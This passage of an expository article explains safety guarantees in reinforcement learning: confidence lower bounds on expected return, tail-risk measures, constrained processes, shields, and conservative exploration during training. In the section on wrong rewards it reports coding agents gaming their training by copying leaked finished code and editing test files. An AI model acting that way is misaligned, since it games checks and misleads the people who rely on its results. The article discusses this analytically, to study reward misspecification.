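# Lower bounds on return as a safety property in reinforcement learning, during training and for the final policy

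## What does it mean to require a lower bound on return?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, takes an action, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Applications include balancing robots, choosing advertisements and dosing drugs. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest average reward, but doesn't guarantee any limit on how badly the behaviour it chooses may perform.

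One way to supply that assurance is to require that whatever the algorithm outputs reach a stated average reward, usually that of the decision rule already in use, with a probability the user fixes in advance. Researchers in this area call an algorithm that meets this requirement safe. This is a narrow sense of the word, and what it guarantees depends on exactly how the requirement is worded.

### Policies, episodes and returns

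The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a rule for rewards, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state. "Markov" means that those chances depend only on the present state and action. In insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, the state might include blood sugar and the size of the coming meal, the action is the dose to inject, and the reward drops when blood sugar goes too high or too low.

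A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, say one day of meals and injections, and its trajectory is the record of its states, actions and rewards. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Many authors discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^(t−1) for some γ between 0 and 1. The examples below use returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, which requires knowing the smallest and largest possible returns.

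The expected return, J(π), is the average return over all the episodes that π could produce. Returns can vary widely between episodes under the same policy, but J(π) is a single fixed number. It depends on transition probabilities that the agent does not know, so it can only be estimated from a finite batch of trajectories.

In many applications a policy is already in use, even if nobody calls it a policy. Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), sets out the theory at length and uses the example of doctors treating a disease that is sometimes fatal. Their current practice is the baseline policy, whose performance people already accept as good enough, and the records of past patients are data from it. An algorithm can analyse these records and propose a replacement, and the hospital then has to decide whether to use it.

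### The formal requirement

The usual aim is to find the policy that maximises J(π). Since J is unknown, an algorithm in practice maximises an estimate of it, and a policy can come top either because it is good or because it was lucky in the data. The alternative is to demand this of the algorithm:

Pr( J(a(D)) ≥ J₀ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the policy it outputs when run on D. The threshold J₀ is the lowest acceptable expected return. The failure probability δ is the permitted chance that the policy's expected return is below J₀, and 1 − δ is the confidence. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, gave the requirement this form and left the choice of J₀ and δ to the user, who knows how much risk is acceptable in the application. In their experiments they set J₀ to an estimate of the initial policy's expected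 return and δ to 0.05. Later work often explicitly ties the threshold to the baseline. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), for instance, specifies an admissible loss ζ, which amounts to setting J₀ to the baseline's expected return minus ζ. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still states the problem as improving on a baseline with high probability.

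The probability in the formula is over the data. If we repeatedly collected a new dataset under the same conditions and ran the algorithm on each one, then with δ = 0.05, at least 95% of the outputs would need a true J ≥ J₀ in the long run. The environment, the threshold and δ stay the same each time.

The threshold J₀ applies to J(π), which averages return over future episodes, so a policy with J(π) = 0.65 satisfies a threshold of 0.60 even if some of its days score 0.10. Setting 1 − δ to 0.95 therefore does not mean that 95% of days after release will have a return above J₀.

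In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues extended the idea to machine learning in general in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, replacing the shortfall in return with any measure of undesirable behaviour that the user can specify. They point out that such a constraint determines which algorithms are acceptable, whereas an ordinary objective function ranks solutions, so the designer has to establish the property before anyone applies the algorithm. A doctor or a marketing manager can then choose the threshold and δ without knowing how the data are distributed or how well any policy performs.

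The demand for a lower bound came from people who had data and a working policy and were afraid to change that policy. Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh worked at Adobe Research, where the practical problem was choosing which advertisement to show each visitor to a website. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, list other applications delayed by such worries, including news recommendation, patient diagnosis and the automatic administration of the anaesthetic propofol. Reinforcement learning algorithms also had a reputation for needing expert tuning and some luck, so a promising estimate was rarely enough to get a new policy deployed. The difficulty persists in medicine. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, observes that most healthcare work learns from historical records because unsafe experiments on patients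 are unacceptable, and that a high score on those records is not evidence that a policy will improve care.

The lower bound is set at the baseline's level rather than close to the best possible return mostly because guaranteeing a near-optimal policy takes far more data. An older family of guarantees, known as "probably approximately correct", requires a near-optimal policy with high probability after a bounded number of steps. Thomas cites an algorithm of that family that needs roughly 10¹⁷ time steps to give its guarantee on a small grid-navigation task, compared with about 10³ for a high-confidence improvement over the existing policy on a similar task. Near-optimality is a much stronger guarantee than improvement, but a hospital that wants to avoid making things worse does not need it.

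### A bound from Hoeffding's inequality

To meet the requirement, an algorithm needs some way to tell how far an average over n episodes might overstate the truth. Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality in 1963 that does this with very few assumptions. In the one-sided version that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, if n independent quantities each lie between 0 and 1 and S is their sum, then

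Pr( S − E[S] ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2t²/n).

Let the n quantities be the returns of n independent episodes under one policy π. Then S/n is the sample mean and E[S]/n is J(π). Putting t = nε turns the inequality into a statement about averages: the chance that the sample mean exceeds J(π) by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting that expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives the lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

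J(π) ≥ sample mean − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The returns can have any distribution within [0, 1], but this generality makes the margin wide when n is small. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Raising the confidence by cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.005 widens the margin by only a third. All this assumes that π generated the episodes. If other policies generated them, the returns first need reweighting by importance sampling, and the reweighted values can fall far outside [0, 1].

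### Two candidate policies

Suppose the baseline has an expected return of 0.60 and the user sets J₀ = 0.60 and δ = 0.05. In trial runs, candidate policy A averaged a return of 0.70 over 50 episodes and candidate B averaged 0.66 over 2,000.

| Policy | Episodes | Sample mean | Lower bound, δ = 0.05 | Lower bound, δ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.70 | 0.527 | 0.508 |
| B | 2,000 | 0.66 | 0.633 | 0.630 |

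An algorithm that maximises the estimate picks A. An algorithm that requires the lower bound to reach 0.60 rejects A and picks B.

A fails the test because 50 episodes are too few to rule out a true expected return of 0.60. By Hoeffding's inequality, a policy with that expected return would have at most a 37% chance of averaging 0.70 or more over 50 episodes, as A did. Its chance of matching B's average of 0.66 or more over 2,000 episodes would be below one in a million. A may well be the better policy, and a user who insists on the bound gives up that possible gain for now. If A's average held at 0.70, it would pass the test after 150 episodes.

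When two policies are each tested at δ = 0.05, each test can wrongly pass a bad policy 5% of the time, so the chance of at least one such error can be as high as 10%, as Thomas and colleagues warn in the policy-improvement paper. The simplest fix is to split δ, giving each test 0.025. The last column of the table uses this value, and B still passes. With hundreds of candidates, each test's share of δ is so small that a good policy needs more data to pass. The usual remedy is to choose one candidate with part of the data and test only that one on the rest.

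In the 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues simulated insulin dosing for a person with type 1 diabetes and compared two algorithms. One estimated the performance of every policy from past data and returned the policy with the best estimate. The other also had to ensure, with high probability, that the policy it returned did not increase a measure of low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma and death. The first algorithm's reward already penalised low blood sugar, yet it often returned policies that made the problem worse. The second never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. The constraint was on a separate score for low blood sugar, not on the return itself, but the logic is the same as with A and B: a penalty inside the objective does not help much when the estimate of the objective is wrong.

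### Safe algorithms and safe policies

The user can report that 0.63 is a 95% confidence lower bound on policy B's expected return. The 95% describes the procedure, which yields a true bound on at least 95% of the datasets it might have received. It is not the probability that B's expected return is at least 0.63, because once the data are collected, both numbers are fixed and the claim is either true or false. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who computes a 95% lower bound of 0.8 for an executive. The researcher should present 0.8 as a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence, not as a level the new policy has a 95% chance of reaching.

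This is why "safe" means different things for algorithms and for policies. An algorithm is safe if it satisfies Pr( J(a(D)) ≥ J₀ ) ≥ 1 − δ, which is a mathematical fact about how it behaves across all the datasets it could receive. A policy is safe if the available data support J(π) ≥ J₀ with confidence 1 − δ. Thomas and colleagues call this "a statement about our belief concerning that policy". Policy A is unsafe in this sense after 50 episodes and could become safe after 150 without changing. A safe policy can also have J(π) < J₀ if the data were misleading.

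When a safe algorithm recommends a new policy, the user cannot necessarily have 95% confidence in that policy, as Thomas shows with a counterexample. Suppose the baseline is already the best possible policy and J₀ is its expected return, so any inferior policy falls short. An algorithm keeps the baseline on 96% of datasets and switches to an inferior policy on the other 4%. Its failure rate of 4% is within the permitted 5%, so it is safe by the definition, yet every change it recommends is for the worse. This is possible because the definition limits how often the algorithm does harm across all datasets, including the many on which it keeps the baseline, but not what share of its changes are harmful.

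An algorithm can meet this requirement without learning anything. If it ignores the data and always returns the baseline, then J(a(D)) = J₀ every time and it never fails. If the user sets J₀ higher than the baseline's return, the algorithm can always answer "no solution found", which Thomas's definition allows and does not count as a failure. In the dissertation, Thomas drops the name "high confidence policy improvement" because the methods make a worse policy unlikely but do not guarantee an improvement with high confidence. A useful algorithm has to be safe and also return good new policies often, and showing that it does takes experiments as much as proofs.

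Newer papers therefore report two rates. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) measure a mistake rate, the probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline, and an improvement rate, the probability of returning a strictly better one. Always keeping the baseline would score zero on both. Their method learns a rule for whether to treat each person, and the rule can abstain and default to the baseline where the evidence is weak. The method tries five settings for how readily the rule abstains, splits δ across the five tests, and returns the first candidate whose lower bound shows an improvement. *CSPI-MT* (2024) addresses the same trade-off. A test that errs far less often than δ permits is safe but may reject good policies, so CSPI-MT aims for error rates that match the promised δ while detecting more of the policies that beat the baseline.

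On synthetic data, with δ = 0.05, Sawarni and colleagues kept the mistake rate at or below 5% over more than 2,000 repetitions. With 1,000 or more samples, their method had the highest improvement rate of those they compared. With 500 or fewer, a simpler method did better. It picks the policy with the highest estimate, then tests it once against the baseline. Each simulated person received a single decision, which makes the statistics far easier than in a task with long episodes.

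## Which risks does a bound on expected return cover?

A new policy can turn out badly in two ways. The user may have overestimated its expected return because the data were scarce or happened to be favorable, or the estimate may be right and a particular episode may still go wrong by chance. Statisticians call uncertainty about the true expected return epistemic and chance variation between episodes aleatoric. More data reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. With a million days of records, a hospital would know J(π) for its insulin policy almost exactly, but its patients would still have bad days as often as before.

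A bound on expected return covers only epistemic risk, so a policy that meets it can still have very bad episodes. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) notes that in ordinary reinforcement learning, too, maximising expected return does not control the return of any single episode.

### A policy with a rare disaster

Suppose the baseline earns exactly 0.60 in every episode. A new policy earns 0.70 in 999 episodes out of 1,000, and in the other it kills the patient and earns 0. Its expected return is 0.999 × 0.70 = 0.6993, well above a threshold of 0.60, so a test that passes this policy has made no error. A hospital that used the new policy for 10,000 episodes should expect it to cause about ten deaths, while the baseline would have caused none.

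Testing may not reveal the problem. Suppose the user runs the new policy for 599 episodes, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 0.05 at δ = 0.05. The chance that none of them contains a death is 0.999⁵⁹⁹, or about 55%. In that case, the user sees 599 returns of 0.70, computes a lower bound of 0.65, and has no evidence of the risk of death.

Seeing the deaths would not necessarily make the policy fail either. It would still pass with 42 deaths in 599 runs, and a 43rd would push the lower bound below 0.60. If p is the probability of a death, the expected return is 0.70 × (1 − p), which stays at or above 0.60 until p exceeds one in seven.

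Showing that deaths are rare takes much more data than showing that the average return is good. To conclude with 95% confidence that deaths occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, the user needs n runs without a death, where 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so at least 2,995. The test on expected return needs only 150 such runs.

Giving a death a much lower score makes the expected return reflect the harm, but a policy then needs far more clean runs to pass. If a death earns −99.3 instead of 0, the expected return becomes 0.70 − 100p, and a policy reaches 0.60 only if p is at most 1 in 1,000. The range of possible returns also becomes about 100 times wider, which widens Hoeffding's margin in proportion and raises the number of clean runs needed from 150 to about 1.5 million. A sharper inequality would cut this number a lot, though not below 2,995, because passing now requires showing that deaths are no more common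 than 1 in 1,000.

The designer also has to choose the −99.3. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that a designer cannot check in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe.

### Bounding a second return that counts only harm

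The simplest alternative is to keep the reward unchanged and define a second return for harm. If this return is 1 when the episode contains a death and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of a death, and the user can require a confidence bound showing that this probability is below some limit. The simulated insulin experiment of 2019 used a separate score for low blood sugar in this way, and the Seldonian algorithms behind it let the user specify such constraints.

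With a separate limit on harm, a policy can't make up for deaths by earning more on ordinary days. But someone has to be able to recognise and record the harm in every episode, and there must be enough data to draw conclusions about rare events. If the user splits δ = 0.05 equally between the test on return and the test on harm, the number of clean runs needed rises from 2,995 to about 3,700. The limit also still applies to an average, so if the harm score grades severity, say 1 for dizziness and 100 for a coma, a policy can offset a few more comas by causing fewer dizzy spells.

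### Bounding the spread or the tail

Another approach is to keep the original return but measure more than its mean. In a survey of safe reinforcement learning, García and Fernández (2015) describe criteria based on the variance of the return, its worst outcome, and the probability of visiting error states. Two other criteria are common in finance. The value at risk is a quantile, the level that the return falls below in a stated fraction of episodes. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean return over the worst fraction τ of episodes. It equals J(π) when τ = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as τ shrinks towards 0.

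For the two policies in the example, these measures come out as follows.

| Feature of the return | Baseline | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.6993 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.022 |
| 5% quantile | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.60 | 0.686 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 0.60 | 0 |

A bound on the 5% quantile does not help here, because a quantile does not reflect outcomes rarer than its level. CVaR does depend on how bad the tail is, but a user who chose the conventional 5% level, or even 1%, would still prefer the new policy. At level τ, the new policy's CVaR is 0.70 × (1 − 0.001/τ), which is below the baseline's 0.60 only when τ is under 0.7%. So CVaR protects against a rare disaster if the user already knows roughly how rare it is.

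Variance is also a poor guide, because a more dangerous policy can have a lower variance. The new policy, which kills people, has a standard deviation of only 0.022, while a harmless policy that alternates between returns of 0.65 and 0.75 has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a limit on variance would favour the new policy. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) also objects that a policy with small variance can carry a large risk, and argues for avoiding unsafe states directly.

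The mean and variance together are more useful than the mean alone. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance of a return t or more below the mean is at most σ²/(σ² + t²), where σ² is the variance. With the new policy's true mean and variance, this bound on the chance of a return of 0 is 1 in 1,000, which equals the true chance. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the inequality to limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a set amount. *Absolute Policy Optimization* subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean to get a level that single runs exceed with a stated probability. In practice, a user has only estimates of the mean and variance. A user who sees no deaths in 599 test runs will compute a variance of zero, and the inequality will then give a risk of zero.

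Dealing with both kinds of uncertainty requires a confidence bound on the tail itself. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021) get one by bounding the whole distribution of returns, using data that other policies generated. For any level ν, they estimate the probability that the evaluated policy's return is at most ν. The estimate is the share of recorded returns at or below ν, with each return weighted by importance sampling to correct for the difference between policies. They compute confidence intervals for this probability at several levels and split the allowed failure probability δ among them. Because a cumulative probability can't fall as ν rises, these intervals also bound it at every level in between, which gives a band that contains the true curve with probability at least 1 − δ.

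The curve inside the band that puts as much probability as possible on low returns then gives a lower bound on the CVaR. It also gives lower bounds on the mean and the quantiles, and a search through the band gives bounds on the variance. Because all these bounds come from the same band, they hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, and the user doesn't have to divide δ among them.

In experiments that included a simulator of type 1 diabetes treatment, Chandak and colleagues found that their bound on the mean was competitive with an earlier method designed for the mean alone. Bounds on the variance and CVaR took more samples to tighten than bounds on the median. Chandak and colleagues also offer a version based on resampling the data, which gives much tighter intervals but doesn't guarantee that they hold at the stated confidence level.

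The method assumes that the user knows the probability of each action the behaviour policy chose, that the behaviour policy had a reasonable chance of taking any action the new policy might take, and that the trajectories are independent. The variance of the estimates can grow exponentially with episode length. Even without that problem, tail bounds require many runs. After n runs of the new policy itself without a death, a user can only rule out death rates above roughly 3/n. A lower bound on the mean of the worst 0.1% therefore stays at 0 until about 3,000 such runs, and takes about 21,000 to reach 0.60.

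Optimising an estimate of the CVaR without a confidence bound can go wrong. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated car. A short route to the target crosses three hazardous cells. It earns more on average than the long route, but the car crashes in about 27% of drives. The agents plan from a fixed dataset with only a few observations of each hazardous cell.

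An agent that maximises the estimated mean always takes the short route. An agent that optimises the CVaR also takes it as long as the data contain no crash, because it estimates the probability of a crash as zero. The third agent considers every crash probability that is plausible given the data and optimises the CVaR under the worst of them. It never crashed, whatever the number of observations. The task is a toy, but the hospital is in the same position after 599 clean runs, and a risk measure computed from point estimates does not account for failures that have not yet been observed.

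### Constraining costs and states directly

Ray and colleagues reject defining safety in terms of return. They argue that several versions of this approach, including a requirement that return stay above a minimum, confuse how well an agent does its task with how safely it does it. This seems right for the hospital, but it is less convincing for a company choosing advertisements, where lost revenue may be the only harm anyone is worried about.

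Their preferred framework is the constrained Markov decision process. Besides the reward, the designer specifies one or more cost functions, each with a limit. The agent looks for the policy with the highest J(π) among those whose expected total costs are within the limits. For example, a robot might earn reward for reaching a goal and incur a cost whenever it touches a person. The framework defines which policies are acceptable, but not how to find one without breaking the limits during training. Chow, Nachum and colleagues, in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a baseline that already meets the cost limit and restrict each update so that the next policy meets it too. They warn that the best-known alternative, which turns the limit into an adjustable penalty, is safe only asymptotically.

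A limit on expected cost constrains only an average, so, as *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) points out, it can permit rare but catastrophic failures in individual trajectories. The stricter option is to label certain states unsafe and limit the chance of ever reaching them.

A shield can limit the probability of reaching an unsafe state by restricting which actions the agent may take. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) lets the user set a maximum probability p of ever reaching an unsafe state. The method first computes, for each state, a close upper bound on the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state that any policy could achieve from there. The agent starts with an allowance of p and, with each action, assigns an allowance to each possible next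 state. If its allowance is 0.01 and an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, it may assign them 0.015 and 0.005, since these average 0.01. It may not assign a state less than the bound computed for that state, because there might be no policy that stays within a smaller allowance.

The limit holds during and after training. With p below 1 in 1,000, the shield would rule out the new policy in the example, however high its return. The method can enforce the limit without the thousands of clean runs because it assumes a finite set of states, correct labels for the unsafe ones, and known transition probabilities wherever they affect safety.

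A safety filter is meant to make the probability of failure exactly zero. It checks each action just before the agent takes it. Oh and colleagues define the safe set as the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the agent forever without failure. If an action has no chance of leading out of this set, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with one that keeps the agent in the set. Shields usually rely on a simplified model with finitely many states, while filters work on the original states, which in robotics are often continuous.

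Oh and colleagues prove that such interference need not make the agent worse at its task. A policy that is optimal with a perfect filter in place, and that keeps the filter after release, achieves as much return as the best policy that never fails. In Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated control tasks, they observed no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

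The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in the safe set, and that the environment does not change. The first assumption is strong outside robotics. If every dose of a drug carries some tiny risk of death, there is no safe set for the filter to enforce, and a hospital has to limit the probability of death instead.

### When the reward is wrong

J(π) is the expected return under the reward the designer wrote down. If that reward does not measure what people care about, a lower bound on J(π) can hold even when the policy does badly on the things they care about.

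In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models on software tasks. In one group of tasks, called CodeWorld, the model had to implement a feature from a written description, but the environment happened to contain copies of the finished code in places such as build folders and package caches. In one early run, the model recovered this code in 12.33% of all CodeWorld trajectories and in 42.84% of those that earned a positive reward. Zhang and colleagues then removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files against tampering.

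The problem occurs in more than one project. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that, before its defences were in place, coding agents read the repository's history, where fixes can be found, in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4%.

A lower bound on expected return computed from the rewards in that early CodeWorld run would have been statistically sound, since the model did earn those rewards. But it would have been little use for predicting how well the model writes a feature when there is no finished copy available. Collecting more episodes would only have tightened the bound on return when a copy is available. Copying also raises the recorded return, so it makes a policy more likely to pass a test against a baseline that writes the code itself.

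A separate cost function may penalise what the reward misses, but it can be wrong too. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. They reply that designers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they can learn rewards, and conjecture that costs will transfer better between tasks. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. The conjecture may well hold for that rule. In CodeWorld, a cost for opening the finished code would have discouraged the copying, but the designers could not have written it without knowing that the copies were there.

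## How does a guarantee on the final policy differ from a guarantee during training?

A bound on the expected return of the final policy doesn't cover the policies an agent runs while it is learning. An agent that learns by trial has to run policies before it knows how good they are, and when it learns on patients or customers, those early policies affect people too. García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning covers both periods. It requires the learner to maximise expected return while ensuring reasonable performance, or respecting safety constraints, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" allows for an algorithm that is safe in only one of these periods. In their survey, most methods that build risk into the objective are designed to produce a safe final policy, with little attention to safety during training.

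A year later, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Conservative Bandits* that researchers had used constraints on return to restrict which policies were acceptable, but that, as far as they knew, nobody had studied satisfying such a constraint during learning. The survey does mention cases where people have a reasonably good policy and want to improve it by exploring without letting expected return fall too far, but there was no theory of how to do this.

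Wu and colleagues use the example of Zonlex, a fictional company that wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. They model this as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives a reward. Its choices don't affect the situation in later rounds.

### Three learners

Suppose the baseline has an expected return of 0.60 and the user accepts a shortfall of α = 0.1, so the threshold is J₀ = 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54. The best possible policy, which nobody knows yet, has an expected return of 0.80. All the totals below are sums of expected returns, so chance does not affect them.

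Learner A experiments freely, running policies worth 0.20 for 300 episodes before it finds the best policy and runs it for another 700. Its final policy is excellent, and its total of 620 beats both the required 540 and the 600 that the baseline would have earned. But after episode 300 it has earned only 60 of the required 162, and it doesn't catch up until episode 693, by which time Zonlex might have run out of cash.

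Learner B runs only the baseline for 1,000 episodes, then computes a new policy from the records and releases it without testing. Return during training is no lower than in normal operation, but the new policy's expected return is 0.40. For any algorithm that learns only from the baseline's records, all the risk similarly comes at release.

Learner C runs the baseline 300 times and earns 180, which is 18 more than the 162 the constraint requires. This difference is its budget. C then tries policies that turn out to earn nothing, and each run uses up 0.54 of the budget. It can make 33 such runs without breaking the constraint, and then it returns to the baseline permanently.

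Whether each learner counts as safe depends on where the user applies the threshold. Here πₖ is the policy run in episode k, and n is the number of training episodes.

| Requirement | Condition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final policy | J(final policy) ≥ J₀ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total at the end | J(π₁) + … + J(πₙ) ≥ nJ₀ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative, at every moment | J(π₁) + … + J(πₜ) ≥ tJ₀ for every t up to n | No | Yes | Yes |
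| Every episode | J(πₖ) ≥ J₀ for every k | No | Yes | No |

A learner that meets the threshold in every episode also meets the cumulative constraint, which in turn implies the constraint on the total at the end. None of these constraints covers a policy that the learner never ran in training, so they don't rule out B.

Continuing to count after release would not quickly reveal B's shortfall either. B's 1,000 baseline episodes leave it with a budget of 60, and the new policy falls short by 0.14 per episode, so the total would stay above the requirement for another 428 episodes.

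### Choosing among the requirements

A requirement on only the final total suits a user who can accept early losses that later gains will make up. Wu and colleagues discuss an earlier algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, that satisfies this requirement in expectation but explores too much early on to satisfy a requirement on the running total in every round. They also prove a lower bound on how much reward any learner must lose in the worst case, using only the constraint on the final total. Their own algorithm comes close to this bound while meeting the constraint in every round, so the stricter requirement adds little to the worst-case loss. In their simulations, though, Unbalanced MOSS had a significant advantage because it could explore more in the early rounds.

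Zonlex needs the cumulative constraint because it must pay its bills throughout training. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) applies this constraint to learning from comparisons, the kind of feedback used to fine-tune language models. The system shows a user two items and records which one the user prefers. An item's score is its probability of beating the best item available. After every round, the total score of the better item in each pair must be at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's total. In the paper's experiments, learners that didn't enforce the constraint violated it in early rounds in nearly all settings.

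The cumulative constraint makes sense if the losses and the gains fall on the same party. A company can use January's surplus to cover February's losses, but if each episode is a different patient, the normal care given to 300 people doesn't help the 33 who received a worthless treatment. The number of such patients can also grow past 33, because each run of the baseline adds 0.06 to the budget. Nine runs add enough to allow one worthless episode, so a learner could keep giving one patient in ten a worthless treatment forever.

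Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, therefore apply the threshold to every episode:

Pr( J(πₖ) ≥ J₀ for every k ) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, the learner has at most a 5% chance of ever running a policy below the threshold, however many episodes it trains for. Testing each policy separately at δ = 0.05 would not guarantee this, because the chances of error add up across tests. Under this requirement, a surplus from one episode also can't offset a shortfall in another, so the learner has no reason to save up a budget. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) imposes the same kind of condition on every action a bandit learner chooses.

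Li and colleagues argue that a guarantee on each episode has a physical meaning, such as ensuring that a robot isn't damaged while it learns to walk. That seems too strong, because the guarantee still concerns expected return. Suppose a learner chooses at random before each episode, running a worthless policy with probability 0.1 and the baseline otherwise. Its expected return is 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54, so it meets the requirement in every episode, yet about 100 episodes in 1,000 are still worth nothing. The patients are better off than under C in one respect, because each of them faces the same one-in-ten chance of a useless treatment, whereas C gives 33 people in a row a treatment that is certain to be useless.

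Some recent work constrains a cost separate from return in every training episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) requires the expected cost of each episode to stay within a limit. The paper points out that an earlier method that guarantees safety explores without regard to reward and might perform poorly until training ends. A robot trained that way could avoid hitting anyone for months but get no work done, which is fine for a laboratory but not for a factory that depends on its output.

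### When actions have lasting effects

The examples so far assume that every episode starts afresh, but many tasks continue without a reset. For example, a warehouse manager who orders too little this month starts the next with empty shelves. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) considered four ways of stating the cumulative constraint for such tasks and rejected three.

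Under the **long-run average** condition, each policy is scored by the average reward per step it would earn if it ran forever. The learner's actual reward over a limited time can be far from that score. Suppose every new policy earns nothing for its first 100 steps, while it restocks the warehouse in its own way, and 0.80 per step afterwards. A learner that switches to another such policy every 100 steps never earns anything, yet its score under this condition is 0.80 per step.

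**Realised reward.** Comparing the rewards the learner received with those of the baseline avoids this problem, but no algorithm can guarantee that the learner will meet the constraint. Suppose the best policy earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, while the baseline earns exactly 0.60 every time. The best policy then has a 20% chance of breaking the constraint on the first step. The user could allow for bad luck by permitting some shortfall, but Garcelon and colleagues calculate that the permitted shortfall would have to grow in proportion to √t.

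The full expectation removes the effect of luck by averaging over all the runs the learning algorithm might have had, including those in which it would have seen different data and chosen different policies. The learner sees only one of these runs, so it can't estimate the average from its data. It could build a model of the environment and simulate its own learning in that model many times, but this would take too much computation, and errors in the model would accumulate as t grows.

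Another objection to the full expectation is that a good run can make up for a bad one. An algorithm that earns 0.80 per episode in half its runs and 0.30 in the other half averages 0.55 and passes, but a company gets only one run, with a 50% chance that it earns 0.30.

In bandits, at least, a learner can satisfy a constraint on the full expectation by enforcing a slightly stricter constraint with high probability, as Wu and colleagues do. For 1,000 rounds and α = 0.1, they would set δ = 0.001 and reduce α to about 0.0991. Even if the learner received no reward in the 0.1% of runs where the guarantee fails, its average would still be 0.999 × 0.9009, or 90% of the baseline's.

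Garcelon and colleagues compromise by using a conditional expectation. They treat the sequence of policies that the learner has actually run as fixed, and require its average reward from the original starting state to be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would earn on average over the same number of steps. Bad luck in the rewards no longer counts against the learner, and the learner can check the condition by estimating how the environment behaves. Since the choice of policies depends on random data, the condition has to hold with high probability. In tasks with separate episodes of fixed length, it reduces to the cumulative constraint in the table.

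Even the right condition is harder to satisfy when actions have lasting effects. In a bandit, the baseline action is always safe and always adds to the budget, because it earns the same on average whatever the learner did before. In a continuing task, exploration may leave the agent in a state the baseline would never have reached, and the baseline may do badly from there. A step whose immediate reward looks harmless can still lead to such a state.

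In the inventory problem that Garcelon and colleagues use in their experiments, the warehouse holds up to six items and the baseline earns 0.565 a month on average, in rescaled units. The baseline's expected total reward varies by up to 0.651 depending on the starting stock. With α = 0.1, running the baseline adds 0.0565 a month to the budget on average, so starting it with the worst stock level instead of the best can cancel more than 11 months of these additions. An unconstrained learner often violated the condition in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps, especially when α was small.

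The learner also has to judge a new policy over the whole period it will run, since a policy needs time to take effect. It must then compare the result with what the baseline would have earned from the beginning, in states the learner may never have visited. Garcelon and colleagues prove that, over T steps, their algorithm may need to run the baseline for a number of steps that grows roughly as √T. They report that this number is constant for the comparable bandit algorithm.

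Their proof assumes that any policy can eventually get from any state to any other, so the baseline always recovers eventually. García and Fernández note that many risky tasks violate this assumption. For example, a helicopter that has crashed can't take off again, whatever policy it follows. Splitting a task into episodes removes the problem only if the reset between episodes undoes any damage. If one episode is a day of insulin doses, the method assumes that the patient wakes up in the same condition however badly the day before went. Treating each patient as one episode would be safer but would provide far fewer episodes.

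### Distance from the best policy

Theorists had studied performance during learning long before conservative exploration, but they mostly compared the learner with the best policy, π*. The most common measure is regret, the total reward lost by not using π* from the start:

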